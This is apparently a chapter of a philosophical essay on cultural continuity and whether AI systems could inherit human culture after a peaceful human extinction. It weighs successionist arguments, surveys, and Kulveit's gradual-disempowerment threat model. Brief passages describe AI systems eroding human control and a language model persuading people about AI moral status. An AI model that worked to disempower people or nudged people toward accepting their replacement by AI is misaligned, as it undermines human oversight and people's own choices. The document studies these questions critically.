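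*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect people to gradually lose such control without any machine seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have roughly served human interests for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they cannot stray too far from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has yet seen a society without it.

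A song or a creed could spread only if people learned it and passed it on, which limited how bad it could be for them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the middle of the nineteenth century and have hardly any today. Suppose that each person who takes up some tiresome practice passes it to 0.8 others, on average, before giving it up. A thousand practitioners will dwindle to about 107 after ten rounds (1,000 × 0.8¹⁰). Now suppose the practice stays just as tiresome, but AI systems promote it and recruit another 0.3 people for every practitioner. The thousand will instead grow to about 2,600.

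If AI systems also write, select and read the material, a practice can flourish without people to carry it on. A mathematical definition that nobody could grasp used to die out because nobody taught it, but such a definition could spread among AI systems if it shortened their proofs. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people in this direction, because firms and states that insist on human involvement will fall behind those that don't. The winners can then use their wealth to weaken resistance elsewhere. They think training each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

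One weakness of the argument is that culture's dependence on human carriers never protected people very well. Foot-binding crippled girls but lasted for centuries because families continued it to help their daughters marry. Kulveit and colleagues concede that human societies have produced abhorrent results, but claim that those which neglected basic human needs eventually collapsed. That sets a low standard for how societies must treat people, and losing it would matter less than losing a reliable protection.

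AI could also strengthen deliberate control. A reader could ask an assistant to filter out whatever she would regret having read, which no publisher has ever done for her. This depends on whether the assistant serves her interests or an advertiser's, which is not yet settled. Culture that machines make for each other also may not crowd out anything human. Go programs have played each other millions of times without depriving human players of opponents. The harm comes when machine and human culture compete for something scarce, such as attention, money or university posts. Research mathematics is exposed to this competition because much of its money comes from people who want results.

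Kulveit and colleagues mostly judge these changes by whether people get what they want, which is close to welfare. But in one passage they say it would be an enormous loss of potential if humans lost their influence over the economy, even if they lived no worse than now, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. This concern also bears on cultural continuity, because a practice includes judging and changing what one has inherited. People who learned only the theorems a machine selected, and had no say in what it worked on next, would be more like an audience than participants.

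### Whether it would be only a hobby

A sceptic could grant all this and still ask why it matters. Once machines supply the theorems, people who prove things by hand may be like enthusiasts who run steam trains. They do no harm and enjoy themselves, but they aren't doing what engineers did when the railways needed steam.

The comparison is unfair to mathematics in one respect, because people who restore a locomotive usually want to keep it as it was, while human mathematicians could go on changing their subject. They could ask questions that interest them and reject concepts that don't help them, even if a machine could have answered every question sooner. On Kitcher's model, people who had learned from their predecessors would still be developing L, Q and M.

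Usefulness was never the whole point either. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy boasted that nothing he had done was useful. The sceptic can fairly answer that Hardy at least discovered things nobody had known, whereas a hobbyist in a world of superhuman machines mostly rediscovers them. On Hurka's principle that repeats of an achievement count for less, the hobbyist achieves less than Hardy did. People who care above all about finishing science, as Knutzen does, may also find little left to contribute. But these losses of achievement don't show that the hobbyist has lost touch with the tradition.

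English church bell-ringing shows how continuous a hobby can be. Since the seventeenth century, ringers have rung sets of bells in constantly changing orders, under rules that forbid repeating an order. Seven bells have 5,040 possible orders, which take about three hours to ring. A computer can list them in an instant, but ringers still learn from older ringers in the tower, argue about which compositions are good, and invent new ones. Almost none of them earn a living from it. People who call an activity "only a hobby" are judging its importance, and someone who values continuity for its own sake has no reason to think less of bell-ringing because nobody needs the result.

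The objection is more persuasive about funding and the number of mathematicians. A government that pays mathematicians for new theorems would have less reason to keep paying them. It might still pay some to teach, to check that formal statements mean what they should, or to preserve a tradition, as it pays orchestras to do, but probably fewer than now. Without salaries, few people would spend ten years learning algebraic geometry, but some would. Emmy Noether worked at the University of Erlangen for seven years without pay.

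## An AI civilization that carries on human learning

Bell-ringing and algebraic geometry can survive as hobbies only while there are people to take them up. In one scenario, people freely choose to have fewer children over the next few centuries, until the last human dies of old age around 2500. Machines look after the last generation well, and its members are content with how things have turned out. AI systems that learned from human books, recordings and colleagues carry on after them. Some of these systems read *The Tale of Genji* and disagree about how to translate it. The mathematicians among them still use Noether's theorems and know who proved them.

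We can call this history Succession and compare it with Inheritance a thousand years from now. To begin with, we will assume that the AI systems are conscious, that they are as numerous and as well off as the people of Inheritance, and that their work is as good. Because one program can run as a thousand identical copies, which makes counting them awkward, we will also assume that each has a life and memories of its own. The two histories then share the same past culture and differ in who carries it on.

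In Fresh Start, by contrast, the people are human but have learned nothing from us. A fourth history, Strangers, has neither human survivors nor inherited learning. As in Succession, humanity dies out peacefully and conscious AI systems flourish, but these systems have worked out everything for themselves, much as the program AlphaZero learned to play Go from the rules alone. Someone who values cultural continuity for its own sake, whoever carries it on, should rank Succession equal to Inheritance and above Strangers. Someone who cares only whether human beings survive should rank Fresh Start equal to Inheritance, and Succession equal to Strangers.

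### What a peaceful end leaves to regret

Succession lacks much of what makes extinction terrible. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process is bad if people suffer or die early. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad, so our extinction would not be bad at all if everyone chose not to have children. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications. People who hold such views will find nothing wrong with Succession, but may think it no better than a peaceful end with no successors.

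Further-loss views add that being extinct is bad too, because of what the world would then lack. Torres describes many such losses, and Succession avoids most of them. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, would regret the loss of happiness of all the people never born, but in Succession just as many AI systems are happy instead. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the survivor of a plague mourns the poetry, sculpture and philosophy that will vanish with humanity, whereas Succession still has museums and curators. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would be a "second death" for everybody who had ever lived, since nobody would remember them, but the AI systems in Succession do.

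Some losses would remain even if an AI civilization carried on human learning. Scheffler thinks graceful dancing, warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes are among the things that would disappear with us. AI systems could study all of these, and perhaps tell jokes that other AI systems find hilarious. But a wedding dance among beings without marriage or human bodies would be a different practice, even if they had learned about it from us.

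Pro-extinctionists, who think it would be better if we did not exist, need not welcome Succession either. David Benatar, for example, holds that coming into existence is always a net harm, and on that view conscious AI systems would only prolong the harm.

### Whether the heirs would count as humanity

Some philosophers would deny that humanity had died out in Succession, because they define "humanity" broadly. Finneron-Burns collects several of these definitions. Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Ord speaks of human beings because they are the only creatures we know of that respond to moral reasons, but he includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Torres adds that Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of ours, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours.

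None of these definitions requires the newcomers to have learned anything from us. The AI systems of Strangers are intelligent and come from Earth, so Bostrom's definition covers them just as it covers those of Succession. As Torres points out, it would even cover a superintelligence that had killed everyone. Ord's definition requires an AI system to respond to moral reasons, but not to know anything about human culture. Greaves and MacAskill's definition does require descent, but a machine that we built and taught nothing might meet that condition.

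A definition also cannot settle whether Succession involves a loss. If a council counted new plantations as ancient woodland, its figures would improve but the missing plants would not come back. Torres warns that two people who agree that we should prevent human extinction may want opposite things, because one wants our species to survive and the other would be glad to see something better replace it.

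### Descent without DNA

The economist Robin Hanson offers an argument that does depend on inheritance. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he takes the word "descendants" from the general theory of Darwinian selection. By his definition, a thing has descendants if it causes similar things to exist later, with a similar tendency to cause more of them. DNA is one way to do this, but human evolution has been mostly cultural for hundreds of thousands of years. A novelist whose book influences other novelists has descendants in this sense, and so, trivially, does someone who kicks a pebble into other pebbles.

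Hanson observes that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals living alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks future AI systems count as descendants because they are inheriting nearly everything they can from our culture.

Some of Hanson's readers replied that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring, and that he had not explained why anyone should care about descendants of the other kind. The first objection is only about a word, but the second is more serious, because creatures' tendency to indulge their descendants does not show that they ought to. Hanson does say that the descendants who most deserve indulgence are those that inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants and seem likelier to spread. But he values lineages largely for extending our influence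 on the universe, and someone can want Homer to have readers in the year 3000 without wanting any influence.

His criteria also do not clearly favour Succession over Fresh Start, because it is hard to say whose inhabitants inherit more from us. The AI systems in Succession inherit our theorems, while the people in Fresh Start inherit our bodies, our tempers and the way we laugh.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a way to measure something similar. He treats an agent's identity as a pattern of information, and argues that the agent should care about the well-being of others in proportion to how much of that pattern they carry. To stop common knowledge from counting too much, he divides the credit for each piece of the pattern among everyone who holds it. In the simplest version, where the pieces are independent of each other,

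connectedness = (sum, over the shared pieces, of size ÷ number of holders) ÷ size of the whole pattern

Suppose a violin teacher's pattern amounts to 100 units. Ninety are common knowledge, which a million AI systems hold after her death. Only one of those systems learned the other ten, through years of playing with her. That system's connectedness to her is (90/1,000,000 + 10)/100, or about 0.1. Each of the others has a connectedness of less than one millionth.

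On this measure, a system that has read only what every other system has read is barely an heir to anyone. But together the million systems carry all 100 units, so if they are equally well off, the teacher has as much reason to be glad as if a million human pupils had carried her pattern. Judging by the total, she has no reason to prefer human heirs unless being human is itself part of the pattern, and Hendrycks leaves open whether to count all information or only psychological information.

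The simplified formula also leaves out how a piece of the pattern reached its holder. Cultural continuity requires learning, but the formula measures only overlap, so a system in Strangers that happened to invent the teacher's fingerings would get the same credit as a pupil who learned them.

### Replacement as an improvement and as a last resort

Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, argues on grounds of welfare that if AI systems would live significantly better lives than people, we should engineer our own extinction so that the available resources go to them. This argument does not apply to Succession, because the lives there are only as good as ours. If each AI life were a good deal better, the argument would favour Succession and Strangers equally. Cohen would have said that anyone who happily replaces people with better-off AI systems is treating people as vessels for welfare.

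Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend a more cautious proposal. They think our extinction would be a great loss and want AI successors only as a fallback, in case we cannot stop a slow disaster such as climate change or a series of incurable viruses. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants the robot Klara to learn to impersonate her sick daughter. Humanoid robots would likewise observe particular people and take on their memories, tastes and manners. The robots would learn from a great many stories, images and sounds, so no one's brain would need to be scanned. A robot without an individual to copy would draw on general knowledge and on the experiences of typical or outstanding people.

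Since nobody could build billions of such robots, someone would have to choose whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça would let an algorithm make much of this choice. They expect successors who are rational, averse to harming others and fond of what people like, living in a society like ours but with as few of its flaws as possible. Each robot, they write, would still contain the entire human heritage.

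These two hopes conflict. The *Iliad* begins with the anger of Achilles, and a population that had never felt rage or spite might preserve every line and still miss much of its meaning. Cohen did not want to remove even envy from human nature. He would have thought that such successors were better than us, but that we still had some reason to refuse the improvement.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler replies to the proposal by asking whether people should work on preventing extinction instead, including extinction by AI. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors, if ready in time, might thwart a rogue superintelligence. Erler answers that a friendly network that powerful could presumably have saved humans too. He still accepts that a responsible plan should allow for failure, so it matters how much the successors' world would be worth.

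### If the heirs are not conscious

The robots that Lavazza and Vilaça consider realistic would talk, work and help each other, but they would probably not be conscious as we are, and might have no experiences at all. On most views, a being without experiences has no welfare. So if the AI systems of Succession are also unconscious, the two histories can't contain equally good lives, and a welfarist who was indifferent between them will now strongly prefer Inheritance.

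It is fairer to compare unconscious successors with a planet where nothing carries on human culture, and Lavazza and Vilaça think the successors would be better than that. They might behave morally, as Klara does in *Klara and the Sun* when she gives up an important component for Josie's sake. Their continuity with human beings would also give them value. And they might bring back conscious beings, by restarting life from chemicals or speeding up the evolution of simple organisms.

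Erler is more doubtful. He grants that, on some theories, knowledge, virtue and achievement are good for us even apart from any experience. He also grants that the psychological continuity Parfit described may not require consciousness, so a person could conceivably survive as an unconscious machine and still have these goods. But he asks how many of us would want extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished a novel that no conscious being would ever read. He then imagines a world full of programs like AlphaZero that keep advancing the sciences and arts with nobody to notice, and doubts that it would contain much of value.

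This world resembles Moore's beautiful planet that no one ever sees. Those who agreed with Moore may think that unread proofs are slightly better than bare rock. But to test whether continuity itself has value, we should compare unconscious versions of Succession, where machines produce theorems that build on Noether's, and Strangers, where they produce equally good theorems of their own. It is difficult to care which we get, and this suggests that any value continuity has depends on the inheritance meaning something to someone.

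If life were restarted, unconscious machines could keep the libraries in order for fifty million years, until conscious creatures evolved, and then teach them Greek. Those creatures would learn from Homer with the machines' help, much as Jessie Little Doe Baird learned Wampanoag with the help of a printed Bible. Unconscious successors could therefore serve continuity very well if somebody conscious eventually received what they had kept, though they would be keeping the culture for others rather than inheriting it themselves.

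### Human bodies and human kin

Finneron-Burns thinks humanity would be over even if the machines that carried on human learning were conscious and happy. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would also end if everyone lost the ability to reason or if everyone's life became wretched. She thinks these results fit what many people value about us. She concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

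That conclusion goes further than her definition. If a family of bakers dies out and leaves the shop to an apprentice, the family has ended, but anyone who liked the bread has reason to be glad that the baking continues. Her definition also does not require continuity. It requires some culture but no particular one, so the people of Fresh Start are as much a part of humanity as we are.

Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who includes bodies in the definition has to explain why they matter. One answer is that much of our culture is about having a body. She notes that uploaded minds in robots would not feel physical pain because they would have no nerves. They could read poems about toothache or childbirth without ever having felt such pain. This would limit their understanding but perhaps not prevent it, since men have written good novels about mothers.

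Her own suggestion draws on Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*. It makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots have these capacities, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. Williams imagined well-informed and benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. He thought that if a human agreed with them, the only question left would be which side that person was on.

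Nina Panickssery takes a similar position in *why i am not a successionist*. Successionists think we should be content for AI systems to replace us if the replacements would be better. She agrees that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilize or kill her relatives so that kinder and cleverer people could take their place.

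As a comparison, Panickssery imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become highly intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She contrasts this with the slow evolution of apes into humans, in which each generation came from the one before and there was no moment of replacement. She would accept further gradual change of this kind if each generation endorsed it, and might even accept a fast simulation of it if every individual along the way lived a full life. If extinction were almost inevitable, she too would want people to try to build a worthy successor.

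The llamas seem to have learned nothing from the chimpanzees, so they resemble the AI systems in Strangers. We could change the story so that young llamas grow up among chimpanzees, learn from them how to crack nuts with stones, and teach an improved method to their own young. We could also have the chimpanzees stop breeding because they no longer want to. Both changes make the ending less bleak, since the first gives the chimpanzees something that lasts and the second removes a wrong. However, a chimpanzee with Panickssery's preferences would still rather have had grandchildren.

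### A value for everyone or a reason for us

In a comment below her essay, Panickssery says it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it, as a mother's reason to save her own child does. The preference for our own kind looks like a reason of this type. An AI historian in Succession would not have this reason to prefer humans. But if its society later considered handing over to a new biological species, the historian would have the same reason to refuse as Panickssery has now.

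Kinship therefore cannot establish that Inheritance is the better history, but it may still give people a strong agent-relative reason to favor it. A mother can refuse to exchange her son for a nicer boy without proving that the universe is better with her son in it. Panickssery expects most people to share her wish for our species to go on. If they do, people now living have a weighty reason not to aim at Succession.

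One reader objected that biology had also given him a wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to set aside. The objection shows that an inborn preference should guide us only if we endorse it. But most people who reflect on their love for their families seem happy to keep it, so the objection does not rule out letting that love guide us.

A being that isn't human could also have reason to regret our extinction. A person can be sorry to see the last Javan rhinoceros die, and the AI historian might be sorry about us in the same way. But that would be regret for the loss of a remarkable species, and it would apply to Strangers as much as to Succession.

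Continuity is different, because anyone could share the Osaka linguist's reason for wanting Welsh to last. If AI systems spoke Welsh to each other, joked in it and changed it over the centuries, she might have most of what she wanted. So a person can believe that Succession preserves nearly all the impersonal value of our culture and still have a strong personal reason not to bring it about. Hendrycks's formula covers only the personal side. Each agent weights others according to its own pattern, so two agents can rank the same futures in opposite orders.

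*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a less flattering explanation of why some people welcome AI heirs. Most people who work on advanced AI have heard the argument that we might lose control of it, and almost nobody wants to think they are doing harm. The belief that our replacement would be good relieves that tension, so it spreads. This may well be true of some believers, but it does not show that they are mistaken. Evolution explains our preference for kin at least as well, so if such explanations discredit the belief in AI heirs, they also discredit that preference.

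### What an heir would need

What an heir to a culture needs depends on the reason for keeping that culture. The heir may need causal descent, which means that people's earlier work helped produce its own. It may need stored content, such as the texts themselves, or the understanding to use and improve them. It may need to care about the inheritance. It may also need human recognition, which means that people accept that it is carrying on what they value.

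An AI trained on human text is causally descended from human culture almost by definition. It stores the content of that culture unevenly, since a model's weights keep famous books far better than obscure ones, though the machines of Succession could also keep scans of the books. Training seems to give it a good deal of understanding in subjects such as mathematics, but less of the skills that people pick up only by working side by side.

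It is much less certain whether training can make a system care about anything. A model trained on thousands of tributes to Bach can write another without caring about Bach. Training cannot supply recognition, which depends on what people think of the result.

| Reason for keeping a culture | What an AI successor would need | What training on human text supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Existential conservatism | Stored content, to keep works; descent and understanding, to keep practices | Some of each, but it cannot preserve the human species, which is also an existing thing of value |
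| Attitudinal conservatism | Stored content and understanding of the things we are attached to; recognition from us | Part of the content and understanding, but no recognition |
| Object-affecting conservatism | Descent, and enough understanding for a language or an art to do well | Perhaps enough for traditions that live in writing, less for dance or cookery |
| Final value of humanity | Reason, moral sensitivity and a sense of history, if humanity is a set of capacities; nothing would be enough if it is a species | Knowledge of our history and some of the capacities |
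| Unfinished projects | Descent, stored content and understanding; also caring, if a project has to matter to those who finish it | Most of what science needs, apart from caring |
| Debts to the past | Descent, and stored content from whatever earlier people made sacrifices for | Only what someone recorded and included in the training text |

Attitudinal conservatism gives us a reason to want such heirs only while we are here to value things. After 2500 no human attachments remain. If the AI systems have become attached to *Genji* themselves, they have their own reason to preserve it, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone's recognition.

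Caring also matters in practice, which the table does not show. Today's systems help with human languages and sciences because the companies that train them reward them for being useful to people. In Succession, there are no people left to be useful to. A system that had kept up its Lithuanian only because its users wanted it to would have no reason to continue after the last of them died. Descent and understanding may be enough to make an AI system our heir at first, but without something like caring, the culture might not last another century.

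Whether an AI civilization could finish humanity's projects and honor its debts to earlier generations depends largely on whom the work was for. If the AIs in Succession found a unified theory, they would complete the science but would not give Knutzen the human understanding of nature he hoped for. If an AI wrote novels in Lithuanian, the sacrifice of the Lithuanian book smugglers would not be completely wasted, but some of them might not have taken the risk if they had known that the last reader would be a machine.

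### What people tell surveys

Surveys about extinction and about AI give indirect evidence of how people would judge an AI civilization that carried on human learning. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within a century. In two American samples, 69 per cent of 185 people and 66 per cent of 251 people called it bad, as did 70 per cent of 143 people in China. Between 6 and 9 per cent in each sample thought it would be good, and the rest thought it neither good nor bad. The samples were small and came from online panels.

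The survey question defined extinction as no human being ever living again, and did not mention successors. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those that Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Succession involves no such pain and no loss of progress. Many of these respondents might therefore accept it, or they might find that they had wanted human beings to survive all along.

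*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), an earlier study, included a scenario closer to a peaceful ending. It first asked people about a version of Parfit's comparison, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80 per cent of humanity or everyone. Among British respondents who ranked these outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent agreed with Parfit that the greater difference was between 80 per cent and everyone. When the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, the figure rose to 47 per cent. In an American sample it rose only from 19 to 29 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

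In another version, survival led to a very long future without wars, crime or sadness, and extinction meant that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". This time, 77 per cent of the British respondents and 67 per cent of the Americans said the greater difference was between 80 per cent of people dying and everyone dying. But this version added both great happiness and the loss of culture, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to culture.

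*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports on nationally representative surveys of Americans, with 3,500 responses. In 2023, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI, and 38 per cent supported giving it legal rights. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) concludes that most people would give sentient AI systems some moral consideration, but less than they give humans. Someone who holds that view might be glad that AI systems read Homer after we are gone, and still think the lives in Succession count for less than those in Inheritance.

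A more direct survey would describe Inheritance, Fresh Start, Succession and Strangers, with equally good lives in each, and ask people to rank them. If most people ranked Succession above Strangers, that would be some evidence that they value continuity apart from the survival of our species. But the answers might not be stable. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* describes a 2024 experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people talked briefly with a language model instructed to persuade them that harming digital humans is as bad as harming ordinary ones. The conversation significantly increased their moral concern, so whether people recognize AI systems as heirs may depend partly on what those systems tell them.
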